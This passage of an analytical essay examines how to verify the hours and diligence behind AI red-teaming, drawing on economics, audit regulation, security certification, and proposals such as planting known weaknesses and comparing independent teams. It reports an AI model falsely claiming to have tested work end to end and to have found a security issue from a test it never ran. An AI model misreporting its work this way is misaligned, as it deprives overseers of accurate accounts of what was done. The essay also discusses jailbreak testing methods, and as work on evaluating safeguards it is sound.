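In his main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, regardless of education. An amount of education y costs less productive workers y, but more productive workers find it easier, so it costs them only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5, less productive workers would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by meeting it, so they take the lower wage of 1. More productive workers end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by meeting it, so they study. This confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive. The same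 happens for any requirement between 1 and 2.

A doctorate plausibly signals perseverance under Spence's condition, because finishing one is harder for people who give up easily. But Spence also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A virology doctorate may not signal perseverance at jailbreaking, since someone who finds virology easy may find jailbreaking tedious.

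An unverified time sheet can't show diligence, because a lazy tester can write "100 hours" as easily as a diligent one. Verified hours are better evidence, because a bored person finds the ninetieth hour harder to bear than an interested one does. If a developer can confirm that someone kept working on a problem for 90 hours without success, it has learned something about that person as well as about the system.

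Employers in Spence's model eventually find out how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. But a developer that hires virologists with doctorates and receives reports of no jailbreaks may never find out whether they were diligent, so it could go on believing indefinitely that doctorates indicate diligence, whether or not that is true. Spence also notes that if some kinds of applicant never enter a market, employers there get no data that could contradict their beliefs about them. Similarly, a developer that invites only people with degrees won't learn how good people without degrees are.

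### Services that nobody can judge

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services whose quality the customer can't judge even afterward "credence goods". In car repair, the standard example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the work. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, summarize the original argument. Because the seller knows more than the customer, and it is cheaper for the same person to diagnose and fix the problem, sellers tend to prescribe more than the customer needs, even when they compete. In the newer paper's own model, with two competing suppliers and queues of customers, there is no equilibrium without fraud.

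Expert qualifications do not seem to prevent this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One would expect this gap if surgeons oversold to people who couldn't tell, though doctors' families may be healthier. Chiu and Karni also report an experiment in which car mechanics were significantly more likely than students to provide unnecessary services, perhaps because training had taught the mechanics what they could get away with.

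It is harder to tell whether a red-teamer has done enough work than whether a garage has. A garage can agree to be paid only if the car works, which rules out doing too little. A developer can't make a similar agreement with a tester who reports no flaws, because nothing observable happens when a search is too short. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms, the main danger is undertreatment, or doing too little, followed by overcharging, which here means billing for hours that nobody worked.

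Their survey shows that competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that the customer can verify what the expert did or the expert is liable for a repair that doesn't work. Liability is nearly useless for null results, but verification is possible. The survey opens by advising customers to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A red-teamer's equivalent would be a record of failed attempts. That would expose invented hours fairly well, but only another expert could tell if 500 recorded attempts were unimaginative.

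The survey leaves out hidden effort in diagnosis, which it describes as no less important but less specific to these markets. Red-teaming is almost entirely diagnosis, so the more reassuring results for car repair may not apply to it.

### Can a tester's reputation keep them honest?

The best argument for credentials is that the training behind them raises skill, which makes each hour more productive, and that they can give their holders something to lose if they are careless. An accountant who signs off on accounts without checking them can lose a license that took years to earn, and a well-known security researcher can lose clients.

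There is some evidence that concern for reputation discourages overcharging. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from the German Automobile Association's checks on garages across the country. Garages had less incentive to overcharge if they were more competent or faced more competition, and more incentive if they cared less about their reputation or were in financial trouble. The garages differed in many other ways, so the study can't prove that reputation made the difference, but the results are consistent with it.

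The strength of the threat depends on the chance of exposure. Take the specialist who promised 100 hours for a flat fee and worked for ten, saving $18,000 worth of time. If exposure would cost this person $300,000 in future earnings, a 6% chance of it is enough to deter them. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the system has a flaw, an 82% chance that the lazy specialist misses it, a 20% chance that somebody else then finds and publishes it, and a 25% chance that people blame the specialist. Together, these give a 1.2% chance of exposure and an expected loss of about $3,700, which is less than the $18,000 saved, so the specialist is better off working for ten hours.

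The last of these steps may be the hardest to improve. Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist neglected the tooth. Similarly, a jailbreak discovered after release doesn't prove that the testers were lazy, because the specialist would miss the flaw 37% of the time even after 50 hours of honest work.

A long record is much more revealing. Suppose other people later found flaws in ten systems that the specialist had passed. A specialist who honestly worked 50 hours on each would miss all ten only about one time in 22,000, while one who worked ten hours on each would miss them all about one time in seven. Clients who kept and shared such records could give specialists a reputation worth protecting. This works only if flaws surface regularly, as ordinary jailbreaks do. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards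 came to light within days of the model's release. But the failures that matter most, where a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, are rare or absent, so a tester might retire before one happened.

The developer that pays for a test usually wants to release the product and might not mind a report that found nothing. A tester who depends on that developer's good opinion could therefore benefit more from a reputation for being easy to please than from one for being thorough.

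### What auditors' hours have shown

Financial auditors are the closest large-scale comparison. They have licenses to lose, record their hours, are paid by the companies they check, and conclude in most of their reports that the accounts are in order.

South Korea has gone furthest in making auditors' hours public. Companies there disclose how many hours their auditors worked, and since the mid-2010s audit reports have come with a breakdown by staff rank. After a huge accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a new law, in force since November 2018, required the accountants' professional body to set standard audit hours. The body published the first standards in 2019 and phased them in. The standards vary with a company's size, type and complexity. They also weight hours roughly by the audit team's experience, so a trainee's hour counts for less than a veteran's.

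Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that chambers of commerce similarly publish standard times for some car repairs, so that customers can check a bill. But those times protect car owners from paying for too many hours, whereas Korea's standard is meant to protect investors from too few.

Audit hours in Korea rose after the reform. It is hard to tell how much the standard hours improved the audits, because the same law also had regulators periodically choose the auditor for many listed companies, and either change could have made auditors more careful. A minimum also gives firms a reason to log hours up to the standard even when the work doesn't require them.

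The best-known evidence that hours matter is Caramanis and Lennox (2008), which examined the hours worked on 9,738 Greek audits between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to have accounting adjustments that inflated their profits, and the inflation was larger. These companies were also more likely to turn what would have been a small loss into a small profit. The study didn't assign hours at random, but the most obvious bias would weaken these results, because auditors ought to spend longer on companies they distrust, which would make long audits look worse.

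The hours auditors record are often wrong, and usually too low. Surveys since the 1970s have repeatedly found that many auditors record less time than they work. Their firms often agree on a fee in advance and give each job a time budget, and staff who go over it look inefficient. In a laboratory study by Ponemon (1992), auditors under-reported the time they had taken on a task, particularly those who scored low on a test of moral reasoning. Next year's budget starts from this year's false figure, so the next team has too little time and may cut corners or under-report its own hours.

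Whether testers log too many or too few hours therefore depends on their incentives. Testers paid by the hour have a reason to log too many, while those on a fixed fee with a tight budget have a reason to log too few, or to stop when the budget runs out. A published total of red-teaming hours is hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement applied.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has so far failed to require similar information. It adopted rules on what it called firm and engagement metrics in November 2024, but later withdrew them. Auditors of larger listed companies would have had to report figures that combined hours with credentials, such as partners' and managers' share of the hours, staff workloads, training, experience and turnover. According to Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules*, investor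 advocates had long asked for more consistent information to use when voting on a company's auditor. Bramwell (2025) reports in *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* that many of the largest accounting firms and their professional body opposed the rules.

The rules never took effect. They needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the PCAOB withdrew them on February 11, 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) explains that the board wanted any final version to have the support of the SEC under the Trump administration. The project was still on the board's agenda at that point.

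In May 2026, the PCAOB's new leaders dropped all but one of the projects their predecessors had left pending, keeping only a project on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). Seven weeks later, on June 23, they launched a consultation that asked about revisiting old projects, including the metrics, as Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. The board updated its agendas around the start of October, according to Hagy (2026), *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*. An undated list on its website, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes the metrics as a research project involving outreach to audit firms. Even if that entry is current, the metrics are still far from being required.

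US auditors already disclose one figure based on hours. When other accounting firms do a substantial part of an audit, the lead auditor has to report those firms' share of the total hours. That shows who did the work but not whether they did enough of it.

### Points for attacks and minutes for safes

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. When evaluators find a way to attack a product, they score the attack's difficulty by adding up points for five factors, including time and expertise.

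| Factor | Points in the general table |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
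| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

An attack with a total score below 10 requires only basic ability. A total of 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" ability, 14 to 19 moderate, and 20 to 24 high. A total of 25 or more is beyond the high category. A product certified against the most capable attackers should have no known practical attack that scores below 25.

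In an invented example, an expert finds a jailbreak of an AI model in ten days (2 points for time and 6 for expertise), using design details that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). Account bans make access moderately difficult (4), and an ordinary laptop is enough (0). The total is 15, so the attack requires moderate ability. Evaluators also consider other ways to carry out the attack and keep the lowest score. A merely proficient person who used public information and took three months would score 10 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 17, so the score remains 15.

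If somebody then publishes the jailbreak, a layman with easy access could use it the same day, for a total score of 1. The smart-card version of the method deals with this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it, and AI developers would need to do the same.

The time column is too coarse for most of the jailbreaks described earlier. AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour attacks both took less than a day, so both would get zero points for time, and the column would not show the roughly 40-fold improvement between them. The table also equates skill and time in an odd way. Moving from proficient to expert adds 3 points, the same as going from one week to one month or from three months to four. In the formula above, by contrast, a specialist who is four times as skilled always saves three quarters of the time. The points are a convention for comparing attacks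 consistently rather than measurements.

They also apply only to attacks that somebody has thought of. If the evaluators find nothing, the value of the certificate depends on how well they searched. The Common Criteria rely on licensed laboratories to search well. These laboratories must document their work for a national certification body and can lose their approval. The assurance that the search was thorough therefore still rests on a credential, but a second organization also reads the record.

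Safes have a simpler system. The US company UL gives burglary-resistant safes ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30, meaning that the door withstood an expert attack with specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes. The clock runs only during the attack itself, and a witness measures this time on task, so nobody has to trust a time sheet. The European standard also multiplies the minutes by a factor for each tool, so a minute with a more powerful tool counts for more.

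A rating in minutes works well for safes because the attacks are mostly physical and familiar, and because a burglar has to repeat the work for every safe. A fifteen-minute rating is also useful if the guards arrive in ten. A time rating for an AI model's safeguards would likewise need a developer that notices the attack and responds before the time is up, and some assurance that the next attacker can't skip the work by copying the last one.

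## What should a checkable record of effort contain when people and AI systems both test?

AI systems now do some of the searching for jailbreaks, and developers can report that work in units of computing. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red-teaming took about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. One such hour is the computing that an A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, can do in an hour. The ratio of this total to the 4,720 person-hours of the first classifier bounty, about 42 to 1, is almost meaningless because the two units measure different things.

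### GPU-hours, attempts and person-hours

OpenAI's estimate counts the computing that Astra used to respond to attacks, but not the computing used by the models that wrote the attacks or by any that helped them. If Astra needed twice as much computing per reply, the same attacks would take twice as many GPU-hours. A better attacker could also lower the total. OpenAI notes that newer attackers such as GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, test more effectively for the same amount of computing.

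GPU-hours can't be converted to person-hours at a fixed rate, partly because an attempt can be a short message or a task with hundreds of steps. People in the bounties made roughly 100 attempts an hour. At one GPU-minute per attempt, 200,000 GPU-hours would cover 12 million attempts, or 120,000 person-hours at that pace. At one GPU-hour per attempt, they would cover 200,000 attempts, or 2,000 person-hours. Both conversions assume that an automated attempt is as useful as a person's, but a program can send a million variations of a bad idea that a person might drop after 20 for a better one.

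The record should also describe the testers' access to the system. OpenAI's red-teamers often used Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI argues, plausibly, that this made weaknesses easier to find. An outside attacker might need far more computing power to search equally well.

The card also doesn't divide the 200,000 GPU-hours among retesting known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of established attacks, and searching for new techniques. Retesting found no material regressions, and the variations produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The breakdown matters because hours spent confirming old fixes are little help in judging how many unknown weaknesses remain.

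Attempts are a better common unit, since people and programs both make them. OpenAI reports how often Astra resists every one of a given number of attempts by AI attackers, which is more informative than the success rate of single attempts. Suppose a model resists 99% of single attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the model will resist 100 attempts in a row only 37% of the time. But if one harmful request in 100 always works and the others never do, the model will resist 99% of requests, however many times the attacker tries each one. Researchers have to define an attempt before they count, because a conversation of 50 messages could be one attempt or 50.

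It is also hard to give people and models equal effort on the same task. In Anthropic's RNA design test, the comparison group was 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Claude Mythos 5 had two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens. The time limits were similar, but the model could process far more text. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The people's time limit was only an instruction, so some could have worked longer.

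Anthropic ran the model eight times. One run produced a better design than the best person's, but the average run passed only the lower of the company's two benchmarks, which was the 75th percentile of the human scores. A reader who doesn't know there were eight attempts could easily misread either result. Anthropic also ran a 24-hour version, in which the model had two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts. It says this version is not comparable with the human results because the people had no earlier attempts to learn from.

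AI testers can also give false accounts of their work. Anthropic describes one case in which Mythos 5 claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it concluded that it had found a security issue from a test it never ran. Someone still has to check such claims, but this is easier than checking a person's time sheet if the software records every command.

### What rules and standards ask for

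The most detailed official requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it commit to giving their evaluation teams enough time to "design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

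That 20-business-day period covers preparation and analysis as well as testing. The Code calls only for "adequate staffing" and sets no minimum number of people, so at eight hours a day the total could be 160 hours for one person or 1,600 for ten. A company that hires outside evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff.

On qualifications, the Code asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It lists three indicative qualifications:

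- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

A record of breaking similar safeguards is not on the list, although it might count as equivalent engineering experience.

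The access requirements are stronger. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough compute for long runs and repeats. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified despite an early search.

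Companies must then report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must describe "the access and other resources provided" to evaluators and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. A company could truthfully report giving a team 20 days even if its members worked for six. Five samples can help show that a test took place, but a reader would need many more to notice that most attempts were near-copies of each other.

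The Code's rules on protecting models from theft also describe attackers as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means three and each person works 160 hours a month, that is 4,800 person-hours. The first classifier bounty had almost the same estimated total, but its participants averaged 26 hours each, compared with 480 for each member of such a group. To test safeguards against a group like this, a developer would need some testers who worked for hundreds of hours.

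Following the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement begins on August 2, 2026.

STREAM, the voluntary reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is more specific about effort. For full credit, a report must describe how rigorously testers tried to get past the safeguards, for instance by giving the time they spent. It must also give the limits on the model's resources, such as the maximum number of tokens. If people took the test for comparison, the minimum includes their number, qualifications and time limit. Reports must also include some statement of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

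STREAM's sample text describes an internal red team that worked "over 6 weeks (240 person-hours in total)". That equals one person working 40 hours a week, which a reader would not guess from "six weeks" and "red team". The team then spent another 12 hours on an evaluation that had produced many refusals. This is the right level of detail, but the current version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, so it doesn't apply directly to jailbreak bounties or uplift trials.

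For human comparison groups, McCaslin and colleagues also draw on 2025 guidance by Wei and colleagues. They recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, giving people enough time and good incentives, and disclosing any changes made to shorten the test.

### How well do reports comply?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

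Those totals take the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports, so they overstate how well each company did. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. No evaluation in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these results show what companies chose to disclose without it. Reed and colleagues picked reports that were unusually detailed for their time.

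Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published methods with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some chemical and biological tests. These details describe the model's effort but would not show how long people spent improving the prompts.

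Reports on human effort are often much worse. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human comparison, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants. Most of these benchmarks are not safety tests, but the omission is striking because a time limit takes one sentence to report.

Reporting on professional red-teaming is uneven too. OpenAI says four private organizations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. It describes their access in some detail, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. But it doesn't say how many hours any of them spent, so a reader can't tell whether they found nothing after four days of work or after four months.

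### What belongs in the record

A useful record would let a reader reconstruct who did what, for how long, and why they stopped. The table lists its main parts.

| Part of the record | What to report | Who could check it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | Total, median and range, by role | An auditor, from time sheets and payroll | Count meetings as testing, or pad the hours |
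| Active time | Hours with recorded activity, and how long a gap may last | Whoever runs the test system, from its logs | Send a message every few minutes to keep the clock running |
| Attempts | Number, definition, and share that are near-copies | Anyone with the logs, using software to find near-copies | Send trivial variations, or split one conversation into many |
| Access | Model version, safeguards, feedback and inside information | An auditor who compares the developer's account with the testers' | Grant full access only for the last few days |
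| Skills by role | Relevant practice of those who attacked, advised and graded | An auditor who contacts previous clients | Name a famous expert who worked for an hour |
| Stopping rule | The hours, date or results that would end the test | Anyone, if a third party holds a dated copy | Write a rule loose enough to fit any ending |
| Progress over time | When testers made each find and tried each new approach | An auditor, from timestamps | Hold back early finds and submit them later |

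For automated testing, the record should separately list the compute used by the attackers, their helpers and the target. It should also give the number of attempts and the number of different attackers, with ten thousand runs of one program counted as ten thousand attempts by one attacker.

Active Site's laboratory trial is a good model for recording hours. Hong and colleagues counted someone as attending a four-hour session only if they were physically present for at least 90% of it, or 3 hours and 36 minutes. Participants counted as completing the program if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks before the end. Anyone who qualified by attendance therefore spent at least 126 hours in the laboratory. An independent committee of three used attendance logs and completion times to decide who qualified, without knowing which participants had access to AI.

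The trial's rule on engagement was much weaker, requiring only one recorded search, query or training event during the eight weeks. Someone could attend every session and hardly use the models, and some participants came close to that. Red-teaming reports should therefore give active time alongside attendance. Active time alone would understate some testers' effort, because one who spends 40 minutes thinking before sending a message may be working harder than one who sends 60 messages.

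Testers should register the stopping rule before they start, because a developer that can end the test at any time can stop while the results still look good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes checklist items for planning the analysis in advance and reporting "externally verifiable pre-run readiness checks". A red team could register its stopping rule at the same time, for example that it will stop after 500 hours of work, or after 100 hours without a new finding.

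The timing of finds can matter as much as their number. Suppose two teams each find ten weaknesses in 500 hours. One finds all ten in the first 100 hours, while the other finds one every 50 hours. The second team would probably find another soon if it kept going. For the first team, 400 hours without a find could mean that few weaknesses remain, or that the testers had run out of ideas or stopped trying. The developer can tell these explanations apart only if it knows of some weaknesses that the testers don't.

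### Planting known weaknesses

Researchers can plant weaknesses in a test copy of the system and count how many the testers find. Software engineers call this error seeding. If testers find 15 of 20 planted weaknesses and nine real ones, a simple estimate is that they found three quarters of the real ones too. That would make 12 real weaknesses in all, with three still to find.

Planting several flaws tests diligence far better than waiting to see whether someone misses a real one. In the earlier example of hidden effort, a specialist who worked for 100 hours had an 86% chance of finding a flaw, and one who stopped after ten hours had an 18% chance. Suppose the developer plants ten flaws, and each specialist has the same chance as before of finding each one, independently of the others. The first specialist would find 8.6 on average, and the second would find 1.8. If passing requires finding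 at least six, the first would fail less than 1% of the time, and the second would pass less than 1% of the time.

The result measures skill multiplied by hours, so a generalist with a quarter of the specialist's skill could match the specialist's result by working for 400 hours. That is fine for anyone judging a null result, who needs to know how good the search was. But finding every planted weakness doesn't prove that the search was complete. Testers who find each weakness 74% of the time would find all ten about one time in 20.

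Planted weaknesses would also give testers something to find in studies that would otherwise record no successes. If testers log the time of each find, researchers can see whether the success rate rises or falls as people keep working. They could also compare human and automated effort. If people found six of ten planted weaknesses in 200 person-hours, and automated attackers found six in 20,000 GPU-hours, one person-hour would have been worth about 100 GPU-hours on those weaknesses. The rate would be different for other weaknesses or a better attacker.

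The main difficulty is making the planted weaknesses realistic. Developers can plant only the kinds of weakness they can imagine, which are probably easier to find than the ones they overlooked. A high score would then exaggerate how well the testers had searched for real weaknesses. In the first classifier bounty, one participant found a programming error that the researchers hadn't known about. That was a more realistic test than most planted weaknesses would be, but one discovery isn't enough to estimate what share of such errors the group would have caught.

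Testers shouldn't know how many weaknesses have been planted, or they may stop when they have found them all. Someone outside the testing team should choose the weaknesses and keep the list. The developer also has to make sure that none of them ends up in the released product.

### Comparing two independent teams

Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate how much both have missed, without any plants. Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with 4 in common. B found 4 of A's 12, or a third of them. If B also found a third of all the weaknesses, then its 10 finds are a third of the total, and there are 30. In general, the estimate is

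N = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common,

or 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 here. The teams found 18 different weaknesses between them, so an estimated 12 remain. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate is rough because there are so few finds. One more shared find would lower it to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. People could also disagree about what counts as the same weakness, which matters when one match changes the estimate this much.

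The estimate is usually too low, because teams tend to find the same weaknesses. They may have read the same papers, trained in the same field or started with the same well-known attacks. Some weaknesses are also easier for anyone to find. Suppose a system has 40 weaknesses, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 obscure ones. On average, each team would find 11 weaknesses, with 6.7 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 18, which would leave about three still to be found, when about 25 would actually remain.

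In an extreme case, two copies of the same AI attacker find the same 12 weaknesses, and the formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, as if none were left to find. Comparing a human team with an automated one is better because they probably have different habits. But the people should not use the automated attacker's methods or results until both searches are over.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they will have few finds in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. The same happens if the developer fixes one team's finds before the other starts. Both teams therefore need the same instructions and an unchanged copy of the system.

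This method fails when neither team finds a universal jailbreak, which is when a developer would most like to use it, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. The teams could compare lesser failures, such as single harmful answers, but that would be weak evidence about whether a rare universal method exists. Planted weaknesses are more useful in this case because they can show whether the testers were able to detect something as hard to find as a universal jailbreak.

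### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep full logs private, since the logs may contain working attacks, but those reasons hardly apply to the number of hours, the number of people or the stopping rule. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to a third party, such as a government institute, and publishing its statement about them. In Europe, the AI Office gets the unredacted report, while outsiders get a summary at most. The Code also requires companies to keep documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

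A tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log on the day the test ends. This is a short code that reveals practically nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone edited the log. An auditor who sees the log a year later can use the fingerprint to confirm that the log is the original, but not that the tester filled it in honestly.

Failed attempts also need to be in the log. OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix what they found. Failed attempts are more informative for checking diligence, because they show how widely the testers searched.

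Outside evaluators may not want developers to see those records. The Code bars signatories from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analyzing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This rule protects the evaluators' independence and methods, but it may also prevent the company with the best logs from using them to check the work. The evaluators could instead keep their own logs and show them to an auditor. The Code already allows evaluators to send information about their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

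Privacy is mostly a problem for small teams. If a team of three has one virologist, colleagues can read exactly how long that person worked from a table of hours by profession. Publishing only the total and the range would reveal less, and an auditor could still see the individual figures. Close monitoring can also do harm if testers start working just to add to their recorded hours. Recording when someone uses the test system is probably enough, without tracking their screen or keyboard all day.

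Checking a random sample of hours takes less work than checking them all. If a team logs 400 hours and 10% of them are padding, an auditor who examines 20 hours chosen at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one padded hour. Neither the team nor the auditor should be able to influence which hours are chosen. To assign participants to groups, Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician use public random numbers from NIST, drawn at times registered in advance, and an auditor could pick hours the same way.

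A second team roughly doubles the cost of testing, and planting good weaknesses for testers to find takes expert time. Both are hard to justify for every small update but seem reasonable when a company plans to release a dangerous model because testers found nothing. The basic record is much cheaper, because a firm that bills by the hour already tracks its hours and the developer's servers have usually counted the attempts.
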